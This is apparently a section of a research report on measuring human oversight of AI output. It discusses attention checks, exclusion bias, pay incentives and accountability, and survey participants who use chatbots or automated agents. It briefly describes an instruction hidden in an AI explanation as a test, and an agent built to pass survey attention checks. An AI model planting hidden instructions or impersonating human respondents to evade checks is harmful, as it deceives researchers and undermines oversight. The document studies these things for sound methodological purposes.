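Online judgements are cheap partly because nobody sits with the participants. An experimenter in the room can keep other people out, notice when a participant picks up a phone, and restart a trial that an interruption has spoiled. The UCI kiosk could not keep groups out. Berg and colleagues noted that their system could have stopped a session when it detected more than one person, but thought this would be quite difficult in practice.

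Even an experimenter who is present can notice only visible distraction. *A desire for distraction* (Drody, Pereira and Smilek, 2023) cites laboratory studies in which people's minds wandered about 30% to 70% of the time. An unattended study therefore loses some control over attention, though that control was already incomplete with an experimenter present.

### Substitutes for an observer

The most common substitute is the attention check, an item with an obvious required answer, such as a question about favourite colours that tells everyone to select red and green. It detects people who are not reading at that moment, but imperfectly, because some inattentive people pass by luck and some attentive people misread the question. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalysed a survey experiment with four such checks. Between 69%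 and 81% of people passed each one, and the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47.

An attention check can also be faulty. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 41 people (32%) failed one trivial check. Of these, 27 passed both of the other checks, and the group's median completion time was no different from everyone else's. The researchers concluded that a faulty check was a more likely explanation than 41 inattentive people.

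A program can also respond to a failed attention check as an experimenter would. Under the protocol in *Examining Emailed Feedback as Boosters After a College Drinking Intervention*, participants who answer incorrectly see a message saying so and asking them to read more carefully, and they can continue only after correcting their answer. This keeps them in the study, but it also corrects their inattention, which may be undesirable in a study of oversight.

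An upper time limit catches people who wander off, but not those who click without reading. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged whether an AI had solved maths problems correctly. The platform warned them after three minutes on a problem, and after four minutes it submitted whatever they had selected. A minimum time is hard to set because it can throw out sensible decisions along with careless ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people on Prolific predicted which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. Yet final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds. The quick answers were probably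 the easy ones, since people took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice.

A full-screen lock stops participants from opening another window. Zhu and colleagues used a milder version, which logged each time a participant switched tabs, hid the window, or tried to copy text or take a screenshot. Three severe violations ended the session. The consent page had warned that any violation would do so, but 7 of the 19 students still committed at least one. Neither version detects a phone on the desk or a television across the room. A lock can also make the task less realistic, because someone who checks invoices may need to open the original order in another window. (Leaving the window may also mean that a participant is consulting a chatbot, which is a separate problem.)

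Keystroke and mouse logs are easy to collect but can mislead. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a defect had spent more of their time not typing, so a program that treated idleness as distraction would have flagged some of the most careful reviewers. If the task is just to press approve or reject, there is little to log except the time taken.

Webcam recordings show more, but usually too late to help. Kaczmarek and colleagues called their video "invaluable" for correcting lapses in the experiment, but it could not recover the spoiled trials. A recording also shows where someone is looking, which is an imperfect guide to what they are thinking about. In an online experiment, it would show the inside of their home too.

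### Why excluding inattentive people inflates the catch rate

Researchers mostly use these tools to decide whose data to drop. For a study of human oversight, there is a simple argument against doing so:

1. Researchers drop inattentive participants because inattention obscures what they are trying to measure.
2. In an oversight study, inattention is one of the causes of the failure they are trying to measure.
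3. Inattentive people catch fewer errors than attentive people.
4. Dropping them therefore makes the catch rate too high.

Suppose that 1,000 people take the invoice test and each sees one wrong total.

| Group | People | Errors caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Inattentive | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The true catch rate is 50%, but researchers who exclude all of the inattentive people will report 60%. In general,

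cleaned rate − true rate = q × (a − b)

where q is the share of people who are inattentive, a is the catch rate of attentive people and b is the catch rate of inattentive people. Here the difference is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 10 percentage points.

A real attention check would misclassify some people. If 90% of the attentive people and 40% of the inattentive people pass it, the remaining sample has 720 attentive people, who catch 432 errors, and 80 inattentive people, who catch eight. The reported rate is then 55%, which is between the rate for everyone and the rate for attentive people.

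The claim that inattentive people catch fewer errors needs evidence in each case. The quick answers in the study by Spillner and colleagues are weak evidence against it. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases that each participant saw, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how participants who answered quickly handled wrong suggestions.

Excluding inattentive people can also bias a comparison between two review screens. Suppose a new screen has a long explanation that bores people, so only 60% stay attentive instead of 80%. If attentive people catch 60% of errors and inattentive people catch 10% on either screen, the new screen lowers the overall catch rate from 50% to 40%. After exclusions, the rate is 60% for both screens, and the researchers wrongly conclude that the new screen does no harm.

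Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, showed that dropping people for failing a check given after the treatment can cause serious bias. Failure rates can differ between groups. In the experiment in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that framed immigration in different ways, and one check tested whether they had recognised the framing. In the control group, 2% failed this check, compared with 8.2% and 25.4% in two other groups.

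Dropping inattentive people makes more sense when their answers only add noise, as when someone answers an opinion question at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public opinion, about 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check. Restricting the analysis to them left the results substantively unchanged, with slightly more pronounced preferences. But someone who approves invoices without looking lets errors through, and a company needs to know how often that happens.

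### An attention check that is itself an AI error

The maths study by Zhu and colleagues is a harder case, because its attention check is also a small oversight test. Each student judged 16 AI answers to difficult problems, half of them wrong, plus one obviously wrong AI answer to an easy problem. Students passed the check by marking that answer as incorrect.

All 19 passed, so the check did not distort the results, but with so few people this is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%. The students had also passed an entry test in which they judged six AI solutions and identified the faulty step in any that were wrong. They had to be right about the easiest one and at least four of the other five. This was reasonable for a study of whether AI judges agree with capable human readers and whether an AI's explanation helps people judge its answer. Students were right 83.6% of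 the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. Researchers who copied the design to measure oversight would admit only people who had already shown that they could catch AI errors, and would then threaten to discard anyone who missed an obvious one.

If a student had failed, their answer alone would not have shown whether they were a bad participant or a bad overseer, because someone watching television and someone who trusts AI too much would press the same button. In both cases, a person whose job was to check the AI would have approved a plainly wrong answer, so an oversight study should count it as a miss.

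In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, testers saw a plainly dangerous command, which was much the same kind of item as the easy maths problem. If Anthropic had treated the command as an attention check, it would have discarded the 910 testers who approved it and kept the 143 who refused, giving a catch rate of 100%.

An ordinary attention check close to the AI error would help explain why a participant missed the error. A participant who passes the check but approves the error was probably reading, so the cause is more likely to be too much trust in the AI or too little skill. A participant who fails both was probably not paying attention, though they might at work.

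Spillner and colleagues tried another kind of attention check, hiding an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the AI's explanations. In the final questionnaire, 8.7% of people failed an ordinary check, but 87% of those who passed it failed the hidden one. The researchers first thought that almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but later decided that the hidden check was badly designed. It came in the easiest case of the set, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Participants would also have failed if they read the instruction and refused to follow it because it contradicted the data, as a good overseer should.

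### The 120 people missing from the lie-detection study

Exclusions can remove a large part of a sample. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), people read short accounts of events such as car accidents and judged whether each was true. They saw the verdict of a fictitious lie-detection AI, which was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and how confident it was. People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but they moved further from the AI's verdict when it was more confident, especially when it accused someone of lying. Even with the accurate AI's help, they were worse at detecting lies than the AI alone.

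The researchers recruited 493 people. They excluded 66 for failing to set two sliders to the positions requested, 52 for failing to recall the AI's accuracy, and two for giving the same answer too many times in a row. This removed 120 people (24%) and left 373. If an oversight study removed the same share of people, and those people differed from the rest as much as in the invoice example, the catch rate would be 12 points too high.

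The exclusions affected one of the main results. Among the 373, the effect of the AI's confidence depended on both its accuracy and its verdict. When the researchers put the 120 back, this three-way interaction was no longer statistically significant. Loconte and colleagues took this as a sign that attention mattered. But the recall question asked about the very thing that the experiment varied, and people who hadn't registered the AI's accuracy could hardly respond to it. Excluding them is sensible if the question is how people use accuracy information once they notice it. If a company wants to know whether displaying the AI's accuracy will improve its reviewers' decisions, the people who ignore the display have to count. (The interaction was also small, so a modest change in the data could have pushed it past the threshold.)

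Two of the rules probably excluded fewer people than intended. The recall question had six options, so if people who had forgotten the answer guessed at random, about ten of them passed by luck. The researchers also planned to exclude anyone who finished more than two standard deviations faster than average. The average time was 21.5 minutes and the standard deviation was 51.9, which put the cut-off at about minus 82 minutes, so this rule could not exclude anyone.

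### Distraction at home and distraction at work

The best reply to the argument against excluding inattentive participants is that the study itself causes some inattention that would not occur in the job. A stranger who is paid a few pounds and approves invoices with the television on may tell us little about an accounts department. If researchers keep everyone's data, they may blame the review screen for mistakes caused by a distraction that no employee would have.

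This kind of distraction is common. Drody and colleagues combined 16 online studies with 2,972 participants and found that, on average, 38% admitted to doing something else during the study, usually with other media. The rate ranged from 9% to 85%. Most of the studies asked only a yes-or-no question, so someone with music playing counted the same as someone watching a film. The 38% is a share of people, so it is not really comparable to the rate of mind-wandering in laboratories, which is a share of time, although Drody and colleagues consider the two roughly similar.

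People also get distracted when they use AI in their ordinary work. Before the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Another described long exchanges in which they mostly sent replies such as "yes" or "no", or asked the AI to fix whatever had failed. An experiment that excluded every distracted participant would exclude people who behave much like these two.

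The results with and without exclusions can therefore give a rough range for the catch rate on the job. In the invoice example, if half of the inattentive people would have paid attention at work, the catch rate on the job would be 55%, midway between the two results. But the range holds only if the job is no more distracting than the study. If 40% of reviewers stop paying attention after months of correct invoices, the catch rate falls to 40%, below both results.

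### Whether the checks make people more careful

An attention check may also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Nakamura and Imai warn that an early check can prime people and alter their later answers. Spillner and colleagues ask how researchers could test whether people understood an explanation without nudging them to read it more closely.

The evidence for studies of AI errors is indirect. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gallego, Saxena and Voris in which people made considerably fewer safe and fatal errors when they were given a score for how well they paired devices. A score is a stronger reminder than an attention check, but the result suggests that people take more care when they can see that someone is grading them. An obviously wrong AI answer could have a similar effect, since participants in the coding study seemed briefly more careful after a visible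 failure.

Researchers could test this by giving half of the participants a check before the first seeded error and the other half no check until the end. Detecting a ten-point rise in the percentage of errors caught would take hundreds of people. The design used by Zhu and colleagues offers an easier way to get some evidence. The obvious error came at a random point in the session, so a study with more than 19 people could compare how well participants judged the AI's answers before and after that error.

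### Keeping the inattentive in the data

The easiest remedy is to report results both with and without exclusions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* kept everyone in its main analysis, as planned. Excluding people who failed any check would have removed 41.4% of the sample and given nearly identical results. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) also reports full samples, and found only small differences in one of its three experiments. In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, however, findings changed once the researchers had screened out people who failed a check, which they regarded as a reason to screen. The main catch rate should come from the full sample, and the cleaned sample can show how much of the failure to catch errors is due to inattention.

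Attention checks should also be unrelated to the task, so that they do not select people for their ability to catch AI errors. Xu and colleagues mixed simple factual questions and instructions into their study and excluded only 4 of 424 people, which could not have changed a catch rate by more than about one percentage point. But their participants came from a pool with experience of evaluating AI, and a less experienced group might fail the checks more often.

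Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023) argue in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* that even unrelated checks can disproportionately exclude people who are less conscientious or have more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Such people also work as reviewers, so an oversight study that excludes them will describe a more careful workforce than the company has.

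Researchers should set the rules for excluding participants before they see the data. In the chatbot experiment on immigration, the researchers planned to exclude everyone who failed to recognise the framing, but they later loosened the rule for one group, partly to keep enough participants. Even then, 34.8% of that group failed. Their defence was reasonable, because the chatbot followed its instructions in nearly all conversations, but readers can't know whether they would have made the same change if the results had looked different. The plan in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* was to exclude people who failed the check if they "meaningfully skewed" the results, which also leaves the decision until the results are known.

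None of this shows how attentive reviewers are on the job. To find out, a company could compare the study's results with records from ordinary work, such as how long reviewers spend on each invoice and whether they open the original document. Records the company already keeps would be best, because reviewers who learn of new monitoring may become more careful for a while.

The statistical method that Nakamura and Imai propose could help with the comparison. They show that three imperfect checks are enough to estimate the share of people who are attentive, provided that, among people who are equally attentive, passing one check does not make passing another more likely. Their aim is to estimate how a treatment affects attentive people, but a company could use the share differently. If it knows the catch rates of attentive and inattentive people from the study, and the share of attentive reviewers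 from its own records, it can calculate

catch rate at work = s × a + (1 − s) × b

where s is the share of reviewers who are attentive at work. With the catch rates from the invoice example, a company whose reviewers are attentive 90% of the time should expect them to catch 55% of errors, and one whose reviewers are attentive half of the time should expect 35%. This assumes that an inattentive employee misses errors about as often as an inattentive stranger, which the company could check by planting a few wrong totals in real work.

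## Motivation, pay and responsibility

A reviewer may be able to check an AI's work closely but have little reason to. Someone checking invoices alone in a quiet room might read the instructions, pass every attention check, and still decide that comparing the totals isn't worth the trouble. Participants at the UCI kiosk had to finish the task to get the coupon, but they had hardly any reason to be careful. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledged that the device to be paired was "obviously a prop" and that participants probably did not see the task as critical to security.

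Two writing experiments help separate motivation from attention. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 people write product pitches, half of them with an AI assistant. Participants worked in full screen, could not switch tabs, and were removed from the study after repeated inactivity. Some could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Among people with the assistant, those rewarded for originality copied less of its text. Their pitches were also more varied, as were their stories, though the difference for stories was not statistically significant. Both groups had the same controls on attention, so the difference between them must have another cause. Pay may not be the only cause, because the researchers also asked the originality group to imagine a competition. The tasks also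 had no AI errors to catch, so the experiments show only that people's goals affect how much AI output they accept.

### What a minute of checking is worth

Suppose that a reviewer in the invoice test values time at 12 dollars an hour, so a minute of checking costs 20 cents. If 5% of the totals are wrong, and a minute's check raises the chance of catching a wrong one by 60 percentage points, each check catches 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 extra errors on average. A bonus of B dollars per caught error repays the time only if

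0.03 × B > 0.20, or B > 6.67 dollars.

A 10-cent bonus would bring in 0.3 cents per check on average, which pays for less than a second of work, so someone who considered only money would approve everything.

The table gives the smallest worthwhile bonus for different shares of wrong totals and lengths of check, assuming a gain of 60 points in each case.

| Share of totals that are wrong | 20-second check | One-minute check |
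|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.22 | $0.67 |
| 5% | $2.22 | $6.67 |
| 1% | $11.11 | $33.33 |

Participants who expect half of the totals to be wrong therefore have ten times as much reason to check as those who expect 5% of them to be wrong. Frequent seeded errors can also inflate the catch rate in this way.

The same check saves the company more than it costs. If the AI enters 1,840 dollars instead of 1,480 and nobody notices, the company overpays by 360 dollars. If all errors were that large, a one-minute check would save the company 10.80 dollars on average.

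Paying for caught errors, though, would also reward a reviewer who rejected every total without looking. With a bonus of 6.67 dollars, that reviewer would earn about 33 cents per invoice. To make this unprofitable, the company would have to deduct about 35 cents for each false rejection. It could instead pay for every right decision, but that bonus would also have to exceed 6.67 dollars, because a check changes the outcome for only three invoices in 100. The company would then owe the bonus on about 98 of every 100 invoices.

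Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a general version of this calculation. A person gains γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ to work out the answer alone. Accepting the AI's answer is worth P_AI · γ − (1 − P_AI) · β on average, where P_AI is the chance that the AI is right. Solving the problem is worth P_H · γ − (1 − P_H) · β − λ, where P_H is the person's own chance of being right. Accepting is at least as good whenever

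P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Because working out an answer always takes effort, a rational person will sometimes accept the AI's answer even when they know their own would be more reliable. Over-reliance can therefore occur without misplaced trust. In the invoice example, P_AI is 0.95, P_H is 0.98 for a reviewer who checks, and λ is 0.20 dollars, so γ + β again has to exceed 6.67 dollars.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people who made decisions with AI. Of these, 45 mentioned no bonus, and most of the others set the size of the bonus by rule of thumb. Only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected their results. One study paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. At 12 dollars an hour, that 7-cent difference pays for 21 seconds of thought, even if the thought is certain to correct a wrong answer.

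The calculation leaves out a lot. A platform worker who finishes early can start another study, but a salaried reviewer who rushes still has to stay until the end of the day, so the reviewer may gain much less by saving a minute. If only money mattered, small bonuses would have no effect, but people also check because they take pride in their work, find it interesting or have got into the habit.

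### Experiments that changed the stakes

Small bonuses do have some effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In three of their experiments, with 2,508 people in total, half of the participants won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They could also decline to answer at no cost.

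Among people with access to the AI, these stakes raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% in the first experiment, from 11% to 16% in the second, and from 7% to 14% in the third. People without the AI got 27% to 33% right, so the stakes closed only about a third of the gap. People could win 60 cents, which was more than the base pay of 30 pence. In the two experiments where people had to request the AI's advice, those with money at stake requested it less often. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers, so it is unclear whether people checked more or just trusted the AI less.

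Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a much larger effect. They gave 450 people on Prolific seven reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers, along with a chatbot that randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting one. For each right answer, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a 20-dollar lottery. This group also learned immediately whether each answer was right. When its members consulted the chatbot, they rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They rejected its right answers 7.8% of the time, compared with 12.4% in the control group.

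If rejecting wrong advice counts as a catch and rejecting right advice as a false rejection, d′ rises from about 0.3 to 1.2, while c falls only from about 1.0 to 0.8. The group became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But the design does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which reviewers at work rarely get. The feedback may have had most of the effect by showing people that the chatbot was often wrong. The rates also cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and might have differed if everyone had seen its advice.

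Money may not be necessary to motivate people. Gallego, Saxena and Voris gave people a score for pairing devices, which reduced both fatal errors (accepting codes that don't match) and safe errors (rejecting codes that do). If people had only become more suspicious, they would have made fewer fatal errors but more safe ones, so the fall in both suggests that they compared the codes more carefully.

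Other studies found little or no benefit from a bonus. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Some could double their pay for the hour by getting at least 80% right. On sentences an AI fact-checker was unsure about, people working without its help were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, which was not a significant difference. On sentences the fact-checker had got wrong, their accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a barely significant difference. When people saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, the bonus did not reduce over-reliance.

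However, the bonus may have been a weak test of motivation. The researchers had already tried to motivate everyone by explaining why checking AI output matters, and the bonus depended partly on luck. People needed to rate only six sentences to qualify. Someone who is right 67% of the time would get at least five out of six right more than a third of the time, without taking extra care.

The experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) may have been a stronger test, because each participant worked for a low bonus in one half of the session and a high bonus in the other. Jain and colleagues report that the higher bonus reduced over-reliance. People tend to judge a payment against what they have just been earning, so the change may have affected them more than the high bonus alone would affect a separate group.

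The emissions study, *Bias in the Loop*, is the closest to the invoice test. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect on its 2,784 participants. Their attitude to AI mattered more, with sceptics catching errors more reliably than people who favoured automation. Participants also accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A reject button that opens a form could have the same effect in the invoice test. If the company's own software opens such a form, the experiment should include it.

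### Rewarding the wrong thing

A bonus can also change behaviour without improving oversight. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people on Prolific, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept an AI's suggestion or choose an answer themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. A third earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus 6 pence if they had chosen it themselves when the AI was not confident.

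| Payment | Accepted the AI's suggestion | Right overall | Right where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but some people collected them by choosing to "solve" an image and then entering the AI's suggestion. Participants said they did this on purpose. Measuring only how often people accepted the suggestion would have made the bonus on every image look like a success.

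The differences in accuracy are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports the overall gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, with a t-value of 5.04. But that gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, which should give a t-value of about 0.5 with 60 people per group. The 7-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI is 0.25 standard deviations, which gives a t-value of about 1.4, so both gains could be chance. The analysis gave more weight to people who completed more images, and the significance test may have treated those weights as extra participants. The fall in reliance is large enough to be clear either way.

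Researchers can also reward checking itself. In *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), people judged four social media posts with images. Some earned a dollar for each image they looked up with a reverse image search, even if they then misjudged the post. Others earned a dollar for each correct judgment, and some groups received a verification badge instead of money. The paper reports that incentives improved both checking and judgment. In the invoice test, researchers could pay people 20 cents for opening the original document, which would cover a minute's check whether or not the total was wrong. But people might open the document without reading it.

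### Why people say they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans by researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. One open question asked whether respondents checked AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did.

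Many checked because they knew that AI makes mistakes or had caught it making one. Others did not want to look stupid or send a client something wrong, or their employer required them to check. One wrote, "Always as I am responsible for the results." People who did not check said that they trusted the AI, that the task was unimportant, or that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time. This last reason is close to the payoff calculation, which weighs effort against a small expected benefit.

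The survey measures what people say they do, and they may overstate how often they check. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which would not help with a plausible error. For most of the other reasons, Kelley and colleagues did not count how many people gave them, so the survey cannot show whether embarrassment matters more than company rules. Still, several reasons involve a client, employer or reader who might find the mistake, and participants in an online study have none of these.

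### The effect of being watched

An experimenter in the room could create some of this pressure. In List's terms, a live observer may lead people to put more weight on doing the right thing. An audience can also improve performance on simple tasks, so Kaczmarek and colleagues excluded groups at the kiosk.

Being around others can also make people worse at catching errors. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe earlier research in which groups of up to six people paired their devices together. Some people lied about the code they saw to fit in with the majority. In another study, when one member's device showed a different code from everyone else's, that person tended to go along with the group instead of rejecting the mismatch. A reviewer might likewise approve a doubtful total to avoid seeming difficult in front of an experimenter, or reject good totals to look thorough. An audience may also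 make people nervous on a hard task.

The results from Shaw and Nave suggest that coming to a laboratory makes little difference by itself. In their first study, people in a university laboratory rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 20.2% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the online control group of the third study. But the two studies had different participants, and those in the laboratory worked in private cubicles, so the comparison does not show what would have happened if an experimenter had sat beside them.

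This uncertainty is a good reason to consider leaving the experimenter out. Many people who review AI output work alone, unsupervised and mildly bored. Having an experimenter present would make the test less like their job, and could distort the catch rate more than leaving them alone would. If the reviewers normally work in pairs or under supervision, there is a better case for having an experimenter present.

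### Blame without an observer

Reviewers who work unwatched may still have to answer for their mistakes. An accounts clerk can approve an invoice alone, but the approval carries the clerk's name, and an auditor may ask about it months later. A participant from a recruitment platform might lose a bonus or, for very careless work, the payment for the study, but nobody will ask them why a supplier received 360 dollars too much. Having an experimenter present doesn't solve this, because the participant can still go home and never hear about the error again.

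This kind of responsibility seems to make people more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people relied less on an automated aid when they were accountable for accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on accountability, the task and the interface.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) discusses nine studies that found automation bias. Five of them used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform on tasks in which the workers had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive could be a large part of the explanation, but the experts also knew more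 about the task, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of skill.

The payoff calculation shows how much blame could matter. Suppose the company eventually discovers one missed error in ten and reprimands the reviewer. A minute's check is then worthwhile only if avoiding a reprimand is worth at least 6.67 / 0.1, or about 67 dollars, to the reviewer. Many employees would probably pay more than that to keep their manager's trust. A study that pays a few dollars cannot fairly threaten anyone with a loss of that size.

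Blame does not always encourage careful checking, though. A sensible reviewer will approve quickly if managers complain about late payments every week but about missed errors only once a year. If managers instead punish missed errors severely and ignore false rejections, the same reviewer will reject anything doubtful, which raises the catch rate without improving the reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct work. An experiment that rewarded only accuracy, as Zhu and colleagues did with bonuses in their maths study, would not reproduce the incentives of either job.

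Researchers could imitate some of this responsibility without watching anyone by telling participants that they will have to explain a few of their decisions, chosen at random, in a short call the next day. The session would still be unattended, but the researchers would have to make the calls and pay for the extra time. They could assign half of the participants to this condition at random. If both groups had similar catch rates, that would be some evidence that the missing responsibility matters less than it seems, although a call from a stranger is much milder than a reprimand from a manager.

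Researchers should match the incentives of the job rather than try to get as much effort as possible from participants. A large bonus can show how many errors people can catch when they try. To estimate how many they will catch at work, researchers should first find out how the company pays its reviewers, how much extra work a rejection creates, and which mistakes get reviewers into trouble. If the company expects 120 invoices an hour and audits one in 50, participants should face the same target and the same chance of an audit, even if they catch fewer errors as a result.

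## Participants who use AI to answer

A bonus for catching errors also rewards people who get a chatbot to catch them. In the invoice test, a participant could upload each invoice to a chatbot, ask whether the AI's total is right, and press the button that matches its answer. The catch rate would then partly measure how well one AI checks another. Researchers might not notice, because these participants would look like good reviewers.

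An AI-assisted answer is one that a person produced with help from a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about one difficult invoice may still have judged the other 19 alone. An automated respondent is an AI agent that completes the whole study, so none of its answers reflect human judgement.

### Automated respondents

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human. The respondent ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, so a current version would probably do at least as well.

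Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this demonstrates a capability and says little about how often anyone uses it. Prolific and similar platforms track each account's identity and behaviour over time, so an agent would have to build up a credible account and keep it, which Westwood did not test. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. (One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.)

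In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for automated respondents among 5,200 participants from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of participants on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and 1% or less on every other platform. Most of the flagged responses appeared to come from old-fashioned scripted bots.

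Prolific funded this study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the detector identified all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. Westwood objects that nobody outside Prolific can check it. Even if the trial was sound, zero false alarms in 124 surveys is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 2.4%, so the 1% flagged on the better platforms could all be real people. The trial also used only five AI systems, and the detector might miss others.

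In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed the tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If real people failed as often online as in person, and every agent failed, between about 4% and 40% of the participants were agents. The true shares may be lower, because people who rush through a survey at home may fail more often than people in a laboratory. Both teams found large differences between platforms and concluded that some have few automated respondents.

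Cost may have helped keep the numbers low, but it is becoming less of a barrier. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. The commercial agents cost up to $1.81 per survey. Three that anyone can download performed about as well, and running them on a powerful home computer cost only electricity. Human participants had earned 75 pence for the survey. Rilla and colleagues note that this does not prove anyone could make money this way at scale, since platforms can still block accounts. But the lower cost makes the low figures from early 2026 a poor guide to the future. Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific study, told Retraction Watch that even predicting a couple of months ahead had become difficult.

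### People who ask a chatbot for help

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI-assisted answers. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for chats that took place during a study. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.0%).

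An AI classifier decided which chats counted, but its mistakes cannot have hidden much ChatGPT use, because people sent ChatGPT any message at all during only 1.76% of submissions. Use of other chatbots is a bigger gap, since about three-quarters of the 408 also used another AI service and the researchers did not have those histories. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users probably ask for help more often than the average participant.

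Although 68% of the 408 participants had used ChatGPT in a study at least once, 5% of them made 64% of the assisted submissions. Participants risked little by using it, since researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision where the study's instructions had clearly forbidden AI.

Other studies give higher figures. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, analysed the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific and concluded that about 9% had submitted text they probably hadn't written themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy on two platforms. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk for suspected AI use, but could not confirm who had used it. About 41% of the MTurk participants had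 closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers instead of participants for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed some that came from AI. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

| Source | What it counted | Where | Rate |
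|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | Prolific | 1.0% |
| Asher and colleagues | People who probably had outside help with written answers | Prolific | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | People flagged for AI help with written answers | Prolific | 8% (4 of 50) |
| Xu and Malkin | People flagged for AI help with written answers | MTurk | 84% (41 of 49) |
| Gordon and colleagues | Automated respondents | MTurk | 11–16% |
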